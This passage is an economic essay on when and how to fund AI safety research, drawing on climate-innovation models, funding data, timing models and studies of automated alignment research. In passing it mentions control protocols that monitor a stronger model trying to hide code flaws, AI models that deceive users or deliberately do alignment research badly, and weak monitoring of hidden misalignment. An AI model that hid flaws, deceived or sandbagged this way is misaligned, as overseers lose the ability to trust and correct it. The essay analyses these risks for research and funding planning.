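More safety research also has to take computing power from other uses. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, which delays better models for everyone. In the baseline, taking it from customers loses less value if they can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. When capability research uses more than 64% of the total, taking it from there loses less. One leading company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than paying customers, and on those figures capability research would be the better source. This resembles the climate case, where scientists who leave engine research give up work that society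 values less.

### Most safety research does not replace capable systems

The third premise fits AI least well. Someone who buys an electric car no longer needs a petrol car, but nobody buys a safety technique instead of an AI model. *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) tested ways of using a weaker, trusted model to check code from a stronger model that might be trying to hide a flaw in it. These techniques are useful only to someone who wants to use the stronger model.

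Safety research of this kind resembles research that makes dirty machines pollute less, which needs permanent support in the 2012 climate model. Gan's equation leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose advances in capability double the danger every eight months and safety research halves it over the same period. The danger then stays constant, but it starts doubling again if safety research stops, so support has to last as long as capability keeps growing.

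Gan's model avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts. The reasoning is that such an AI, if people still control it, could help make its successors safe. Anyone who doubts this should expect safety research to remain necessary.

Whether companies neglect a complement to their product depends on how much their customers want it. Car buyers want brakes, and a faster car makes good brakes more valuable, so car makers have a reason to improve both. A chimney filter also complements a coal plant, but the plant's customers gain little from it. Research that makes AI models more reliable is like brakes, while research on preventing an AI from escaping human control is more like the filter, because most of its benefit goes to people who are not customers.

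Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. Capability research then had to wait for safety, as one would expect if the companies needed both. But they were responding to incidents that had already happened, and the same response would not help with a catastrophe that came without warning.

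In the climate model, clean research becomes less profitable as the gap between clean and dirty technology widens. A wider gap between capability and safety doesn't make safety research less profitable, because the two aren't substitutes competing for the same customers. A visible accident could even make safety research more profitable. Delay therefore causes little of the lock-in that comes from market size.

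Delay can still be harmful without lock-in. In Gan's baseline, if a company gives safety research no computing power for the first eight months and capability arrives on the same dates, the danger at every level of capability reached after that is about 40% higher. The increase would be larger, but half of all safety learning in the baseline needs no dedicated computing power. For example, the company still learns from studying the models it already has in use. Starting early lowers the risk throughout, but unlike in clean energy, it does not bring forward a date when support can end.

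### Designs that are safer from the start

Some safety research aims to replace today's systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes systems that combine a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets that standard. If such a system could run a power grid as well as an ordinary AI model, a grid operator could choose it instead. The two would then be substitutes, and the climate argument would apply in full. Research money would go to the existing approach because it has the customers, and the safer design would fall further behind each year.

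The water-cooled nuclear reactor shows that an early lead can shut out other designs. AI companies have built their chips, software and training methods around today's models, and a different kind of system might not be able to use all of them.

How well a safer design could compete is much less clear. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if the clean alternative means using less energy, for example with less effective transport, the elasticity of substitution is low. A safe AI that can do only a few narrow tasks would also be a poor substitute, because people would use it for those tasks and keep the more capable system for everything else. Economists could estimate the elasticity for energy because clean and dirty energy were both sold at prices that changed. AI systems with safety guarantees have hardly any market yet, so similar estimates are not possible.

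The case for early support is therefore strongest for a design that can't yet earn money but might one day do most of what today's systems do. Insurers are also unlikely to pay for such speculative research. A government that supports it should expect many failures and may not know for years whether a design could ever catch up.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

In the basic climate model, improving coal plants does not improve wind turbines, but safety and capability research are much harder to separate. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. The system learned to predict their choices and then practised behaviour it predicted they would prefer. About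 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later used this method to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original model with 175 billion. The method came from safety research, but it also made the smaller model more useful than the larger one, and it became a standard step in making chatbots.

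This kind of spillover can cancel much of the safety benefit. Suppose a project reduces the danger at every level of capability by 10%, but also brings every later level forward by a month. In Gan's baseline, one month less to learn about safety makes each level about 9% more dangerous, so the net reduction is only about 2%. Bostrom similarly argued that developments in weapons that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security.

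But spillovers also give companies a reason to pay for safety research. Training on human feedback attracted a lot of money because it made products better. Public funding is more useful for safety research that does not improve products, because companies neglect that research and it does less to speed up capability.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a policy that would encourage both kinds of research. Companies would have to publish a small, open version of each leading model, so that outside researchers could develop safety methods on it and apply them to the full model. The policy is meant to speed up innovation as well as improve safety, but faster innovation is a drawback for someone who mainly worries that capability is too far ahead of safety.

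Capability research also spills over into safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that, across dozens of chat models, scores on many common safety benchmarks rose and fell with general capability. Suppose a company announces that its new model answers 80% of questions on a truthfulness test correctly, up from 60% for its last one. If other models of the same general capability also score about 80%, the company's safety team may have contributed nothing to the gain. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when companies present such gains as progress in safety.

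If a benchmark measures a real danger and scores on it improve with capability, capability research will reduce that danger without a subsidy. The case for separate safety research depends on the dangers that capability research does not reduce. A low correlation between benchmark scores and capability is not enough to identify those dangers, because a benchmark that measures a danger badly can also be unrelated to capability.

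Measurement has not become easier since then. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. A climate regulator can measure a power station's carbon dioxide emissions, but an AI regulator has no comparable measurement and so can't easily tell which research deserves a subsidy or whether the subsidy worked.

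### How far safety is behind capability

The climate argument also starts from the fact that dirty technology is ahead. There is no agreed measure of the corresponding gap between capability and safety research in AI, but computing power gives a rough idea of effort. Gan cites figures from Anthropic showing that safety used about 6% of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. By these standards 6% is low, although the three percentages measure different things and one week may not be typical.

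Effort may also be a poor guide to how much researchers learn. In Gan's baseline, nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%, because extra computing power affects only half of the learning and has diminishing returns there.

Reviews of actual models are more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The first reason becomes harder to defend as models improve. Once AI systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case that the risk is low would have to rest on the other reasons.

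METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

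Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review also does not show that alignment training has failed. If a model can't cause catastrophic harm, researchers have little chance to find out whether its training or safeguards would have prevented such harm.

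Still, protection that comes from limited capability disappears as capability research succeeds, so safety research has to replace it before then. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that there may not be much time. Anthropic gave the reviewers far more information, including extensive private data. They agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

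## Whether early AI safety work builds on itself

In the climate argument, an early start helps because new results build on earlier ones in the same field. Early AI safety work would help in the same way if later researchers could build on it. It would help much less if AI changed so much that the work was useless by the time anyone needed it, or if a funder could buy the same work later.

Safety work can leave behind results, tools and tests, trained people, and institutions such as research organisations and funders. These grow and go out of date at different speeds.

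### How fast growth has to be

Suppose safety researchers recruit and train others, so that a group that starts today grows by 25% a year, but AI changes enough that the group's knowledge loses 20% of its relevance each year. The group's useful capacity is then multiplied each year by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so it stays constant. A group of ten that starts now will have the same useful capacity in ten years as a group of ten that starts then, so the only benefit of starting early is whatever the first group achieves in the meantime.

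The table shows how much useful capacity is left for each unit at the start:

| Growth per year | Loss of relevance per year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 10% | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

If two fields each add 25% a year to their knowledge, but one loses 10% a year and the other loses 30%, the first will have about twice as much as the second after three years and about 150 times as much after twenty. So if powerful AI is only a few years away, how well knowledge lasts matters less, and growth has little time to compound.

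Early spending also has to do better than saving the money. If investments return 8.5% a year, growth of 25% a year beats saving only if the yearly loss is below about 13%.

The growth also has to come from the early work. Someone who joins the field because a chatbot alarmed them would probably have joined without the earlier recruiting, so they don't count as a return on it.

### What survived the arrival of language models

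Economists often assume that a stock of patents loses 20% of its value a year. Nobody has measured the rate for AI safety results, but three early lines of research show what happened to such results when language models became the dominant kind of AI.

Training on human feedback began in 2017 with simulated robots and video games. Five years later, OpenAI applied the same idea of learning from people's comparisons to GPT-3, which had already learned to write from human text, whereas the earlier systems had started untrained. The early work helped to the extent that OpenAI would have needed longer to work out the method in 2021 without it.

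Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Much of their early work was on image classifiers. They found artificial neurons that respond to curves, for example, and generated pictures that make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Such pictures are little help with a model that reads text, but researchers still look for the features a model represents and the circuits that connect them, and many of the same people now do this with language models. In 2025, about 120 of an estimated 620 people at technical safety organisations worked in groups focused on interpretability.

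Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, has done worse. It was the main research subject of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to AI safety in 2005. Companies hardly use its theorems to train language models. MIRI moved from this research to advocacy in 2024, and organisations that specialise in agent foundations had only about eight of those 620 people.

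The problem of corrigibility has lasted better than MIRI's mathematics. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and MIRI's researchers helped define the problem when nobody had an AI capable enough to test. Corrigibility research now has a small dedicated fund. Its first round paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

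In these cases, the questions and the people lasted longer than the technical details. The three lines of research probably make early work look better than it was, because they are well known and most projects that led nowhere are not.

### Tools and tests

Tools and tests can be cheap to fund. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes several small grants that had large effects. One helped a researcher release SAE Lens, a software library for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Another went to Neuronpedia, which began as an idea for a game and became interpretability software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

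A third grant, of $190,000 in January 2024, paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The questions became a standard test in research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

These grants were good value, but they are only a weak argument for starting many years ahead. Someone could have commissioned the questions in another year for the same money, and a well-funded team could probably rebuild a software library within months. Tools also go out of date when researchers change methods, and a test stops being useful once every model gets nearly full marks. The best time to build most of these tools and tests is shortly before researchers need them.

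### Trained people

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. An estimate for 2022 was 400, though some of the increase may come from more complete counting. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. These counts miss many university researchers and Chinese groups, and include some people who spend only part of their time on safety.

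If the 21% growth came entirely from earlier work, an early start would break even when skills lost about 17% of their relevance a year. But some of the growth came from public interest in AI, so the true break-even rate of loss is lower.

Training programmes have expanded even faster. In spring 2026, AI safety research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best-known, reports that 80% of the people it trained before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but the share may be lower for other programmes.

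The field is now short of experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers. If each supervisor trains two people over three years, and one of them stays and becomes a supervisor, the number of supervisors doubles every three years and grows tenfold in about ten years. Funders can pay for more trainees, but they can't easily shorten the three years of training. They can also hire senior people from other fields, who already know how to run a research project but still have to learn about AI safety.

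Skills go out of date too. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) collected the projects that four fellowships offer and described them as "more like a bet than a menu". If a bet fails, the trainee has learned a method that nobody needs. But someone who can design an experiment and spot a bad result can learn the next method faster than a beginner, as the researchers who moved from image models to language models did. Training people is therefore probably the best reason to start early, because it takes years and trained people can change direction when AI does.

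### Institutions and the money they handle

Funding has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The thirteen funders that Manifund lists gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Together they have about 140 staff for this work, including support staff.

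*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

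However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience supports the claim. The fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in grants in its main 2026 round, but it recommended $63 million. The head of the organisation that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delayed decisions.

Governments can build some institutions quickly. The UK AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and had about 75 people working on AI safety by 2025. It grew this quickly partly because it could hire people others had already trained, including the creator of SAE Lens, who now leads its work on model transparency. A government building a similar institute in a field with no trained people would have to wait for people to be trained.

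Institutions can also disappear suddenly. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which produced much of the early research on AI risk, closed in 2024 after 19 years. Its papers are still available and its researchers can work elsewhere, but a funder cannot be sure that an organisation it sets up today will still exist when AI becomes dangerous.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

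*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) asks how the value of work on the largest risks to humanity depends on when people do it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that people who start early see the danger less clearly and may waste more effort. They might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then learn that a different kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

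Ord gives four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more wasted work.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill learned at the start of a career is useful for longer than one learned near the end.
- **Growth.** An hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people cannot speed it up much. Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

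Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and recruiting, and doing more specific research after that. Some early research would still be needed to find out whether the risk was real and to persuade other academics to take it seriously.

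Human feedback is a counterexample to a strict version of this advice. Specific research from 2017, well within the decade that Ord wanted to use mainly for building, became a standard method. What happened to agent foundations fits the worry about nearsightedness better.

The advice also depended on forecasts. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Many forecasters now expect such AI within a few years. The decade for building ended in 2024, so more specific research is due even on Ord's original schedule. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection if such AI will probably resemble the systems researchers can already study.

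In a more recent interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI has special advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected. But Ord still wants a balanced mix of projects, because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. A ten-year plan would be wasted if AI arrived in three years, but could be very valuable if AI arrived in twenty.

### Preparing for an early or a late arrival

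*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do specific research early even if AI is probably far off. Only the people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, whereas many others will have time to help if it comes later.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem of unknown difficulty adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year therefore adds less when the total is larger. Suppose the field will have done 2,000 researcher-years of work if AI arrives in ten years, and 20,000 if it arrives in forty. One more researcher-year would add ten times as much to the chance of a solution in the first case.

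This gives a formula for the value of work aimed at an early arrival compared with work aimed at a late one:

value of soon / value of later = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work the problem will eventually receive. "Soon" (S) meant within 20 years and "later" (L) meant 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely.

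A second version assumed that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the field today leaves it 1% larger permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was three times as much for the late case, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Assuming this growth therefore reversed the answer. A different choice of estimates could also reverse it, since the colleagues' figures for r_L / r_S alone ranged from 1.4 to 30.

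Shorter forecasts mainly change p_S / p_L, which rises from 0.22 to 1 if an early arrival is now as likely as a late one. With the other estimates unchanged, the first version then favours work aimed at an early arrival by 15 to 1, and the second by 3 to 1. The other estimates are also eleven years old, but if they still hold, the second version favours this work whenever an early arrival is more than a third as likely as a late one.

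*AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) summarises a later project based on the expectation that superintelligent AI was probably many years away and would be designed differently from the systems of the time. That was a reason to build up research ability rather than solve problems specific to those systems. Researchers who now expect powerful AI to be a larger version of current language models have less reason to avoid work specific to those models.

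### How fast a funder should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the question with a single funder who wants to maximise the chance of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The funder has stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or through laws. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses, the stocks change each year by these amounts:

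Money: r × M − x_R − x_I

Research: x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Influence: c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The terms x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, and r is the growth rate of unspent money, which starts at 20% and falls to 8.5%. The last term in each of the other two equations is decay. Research loses 3% of its value a year, so half is left after 23 years, while influence loses about half its value in less than three years. The term c is how much influence a dollar buys. It falls as more people compete for influence, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

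The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, which is a strong reason to spread the work out. Suppose a funder receives $1 million a year for ten years, and that $1 million spent in one year buys one unit of research. If the funder spends the money as it arrives, it ends up with about 8.8 units. If it invests everything at 8.5% and spends the resulting $14.8 million in the last year, it gets only about 2.2 units. Even if research lost 20% of its value a year, steady spending would leave about 4.5 units. So a field can benefit from an early start even if it doesn't grow, provided a late rush is as inefficient as Cook and Corlouer assume.

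They expected the rush of research in the last months before AGI to be even less efficient. They guessed that ten times as much money in those months would produce only about 12% more research. Doubling the earlier research, however, would make the last-minute work 23% more productive.

As the funder's research and influence grow, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of a good outcome if AGI had arrived in 2022.

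| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. The date of AGI matters most when the problem is hard, because the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve if AGI is close, but can save and get there later if it is far off. Choosing the best schedule also gains less when AGI is distant. For a hard problem and a 2050 date, the best schedule is less than 2% better than spending a constant 4% a year, compared with 39% better for a medium problem and a 2030 date.

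These numbers depend on guesses. Cook, who made them, reports having thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. The 3% decay of research looks too low even by Cook's own reasoning, which was that between 1% and 30% of current research on language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022, that is a loss of about 4 to 15% a year. (Cook's calculation divided by 38 years instead.)

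Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and found that the constant spending rate that did best overall was only 4 to 6% a year. This still supports spending faster than funders did in 2022, but it is weak support for rates as high as 35%.

Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model with two stocks. One holds things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and the other holds things that fade quickly, such as safety measures for current systems. The funder can use up the first stock to produce the second. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should convert no more than about 3% of the first stock a year at first and save most of the effort for when AGI is likely to arrive. If the median date is 2030, the funder should convert 5 to 10% a year. This resembles Ord's advice to build first and do the specific work later.

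The 2030 rows are now the most relevant, but they are based on the funder having eight years. With less time, saved money earns less before it is needed, which favours faster spending. A five-year training programme also becomes a worse choice than research that could be ready in two years.

### The case for investing first

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens reached a conclusion more favorable to waiting. In Dickens's model, funders decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research; otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

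When AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, the best plan is to spend nothing and invest everything. If the median date for AGI is 100 years away, funders should wait 50 years and then spend about 1% a year. If it is around 2050, spending should peak at about 3% a year. If it is only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived.

Two assumptions explain much of why Dickens's spending rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's. First, Dickens assumes that leftover money is still valuable after AGI. An earlier draft without this assumption found that funders should spend a much larger share of their money each decade, and in some cases all of it at once. Second, Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a dollar spent in a late rush buys as much research as it would with steadier spending. The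 shortage of supervisors and grantmakers is good evidence against this second assumption.

In reply to a reader, Dickens applied the model to people instead of money. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting and training increase its labour by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050, then under this model everyone should work on recruiting and training until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour should go to research afterwards. The result changed little when Dickens allowed researchers to keep working for many years, with 3% leaving annually. So investing first can mean starting early, if the investment is in people. But nobody would do safety research before 2050 under this plan, so it would fail badly if AGI arrived in 2030.

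Saved money can also be lost before it is spent, a risk that neither model fully covers. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, which funded much of the early work on AI safety. More than half of it was Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

Much of today's AI safety funding depends on AI companies. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough for about $37 billion a year across all causes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that other large safety funders are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought such a loss might not matter, because safety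 funding would be worth much less in that world.

That is plausible if the crash comes from a long slowdown in AI that also reduces the danger. But a slowdown would give the field time for the slow projects Ord recommended just when it had lost the money for them. A funder that had already trained researchers would lose less, as long as it could still pay their salaries.

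## Whether automated research favours waiting

Saving money looks much better if research is about to become cheap. A funder with $300,000 can pay an experienced researcher for about a year today. If AI systems can soon do the same work for a thirtieth of the price, that money will buy thirty years of research, and whatever the human researcher finds in the meantime may hardly matter.

### The argument for waiting

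This is the strongest argument against early human work on AI safety. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will soon do safety research about as well as good human researchers, for far less money.
2. Their work can replace early human work. A result that a machine produces in 2028 is as useful as one that a person produces in 2026, provided it arrives in time.
3. There will be so much automated research that whatever people do beforehand will be a tiny part of the total.
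4. Saved money can buy this research, and people will have time to use the results before AI becomes dangerous.

Economists reason in much the same way when they recommend postponing emission cuts because clean technology will get cheaper by itself, as it does in the DICE model. That assumption fits automated researchers better than it fits solar panels, because AI companies have commercial reasons to build systems that can do research. The price of automated research will therefore probably fall even if safety funders spend nothing.

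Goulder and Mathai found that the prospect of cheaper emissions cuts is a reason to postpone cuts, but not to postpone the research that makes them cheaper. Similarly, if some early safety work makes later automated work better, a funder should not postpone that early work, even if automation is a reason to postpone other safety work.

AI also differs from climate in a way that weakens the case for waiting. Solar panels can get cheaper without making coal plants dirtier, but safety research gets cheaper because AI systems become more capable, which also makes them more dangerous. The danger therefore grows while a funder waits for research costs to fall.

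### How much research AI systems already do

OpenAI has published two measurements of its research staff's use of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

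In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at monitoring training runs in 79% of cases, but at writing the code that serves models to users in only 25%.

AI agents can be expensive in total even when each task is cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 in a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day. A safety funder who wants to do research at the same pace will need a lot of money, which is a reason to save.

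Research also requires choosing good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding in *TasteVal*. They gave an AI model one of eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and their best attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison.

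The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to do equally well. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

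TasteVal probably overstates the models' research ability. Each problem came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also found no experiments, by models or human experts, with a component new to the literature. Because every problem was fixed in advance, TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

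Automated research is already speeding up AI development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

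The estimate changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one METR found had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Forecasts that changed this much so quickly could change again, but several of their simpler methods also give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

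So the first premise looks good for research in general, at least when success is easy to measure.

### AI systems doing alignment research

The best result so far in automated alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules. For each failure, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores and tried again.

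The best methods substantially reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general ability. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the researchers did worse than the agents. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

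The experiment shows that a funder should hesitate before paying people to spend a year raising scores on an existing safety benchmark. But the participants had only eight hours, so it doesn't show what they could have done in a few months.

AI models did much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs to which experienced researchers had confidently given clearly different scores. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the other models scored close to chance.

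The researchers found this hard too, and their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. The benchmark's 77% applies to the clearest cases, which Baig and colleagues selected afterwards. If experienced researchers barely agree on what is worth doing, a funder has less reason to trust early human work, but also no reliable way to tell whether an automated researcher has chosen well.

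Results from other fields are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies in political economy better than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI proposals with papers published a year later and found nearly the opposite. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Part of the disagreement may come from judging proposals against later papers, since a proposal can differ from what researchers went on to do and still be good.

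### Work that is hard to check

Chen and colleagues could automate their research because other people had already built the benchmarks. Without a test for deception, an agent trying to reduce it has no score to improve. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes running experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Today's AI is well suited to running experiments. Designing the measure is often the hardest part of alignment research, and Cotton-Barratt argues that companies could automate the rest without automating that part.

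The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between experimental and conceptual work in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). People can judge experiments by the ordinary standards of science, but conceptual work depends more on argument and intuition, so bad results are harder to spot. Carlsmith thinks safe automation has a real chance, and suggests automating experimental work first and using it to get better at checking conceptual work. Automation could still fail if people can't evaluate the research, if the AIs deliberately do it badly, or if companies don't leave enough time for it.

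An undetected error matters more in safety research than in most fields. If an automated researcher designs a slow chip, engineers will find out when they run it, but if it wrongly concludes that a model would never deceive its users, nobody may find out until the model deceives them. Chen and colleagues cite work by Bowkis and others arguing that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes through.

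AI companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. Hard-to-check safety work may therefore be among the last research that AI does well.

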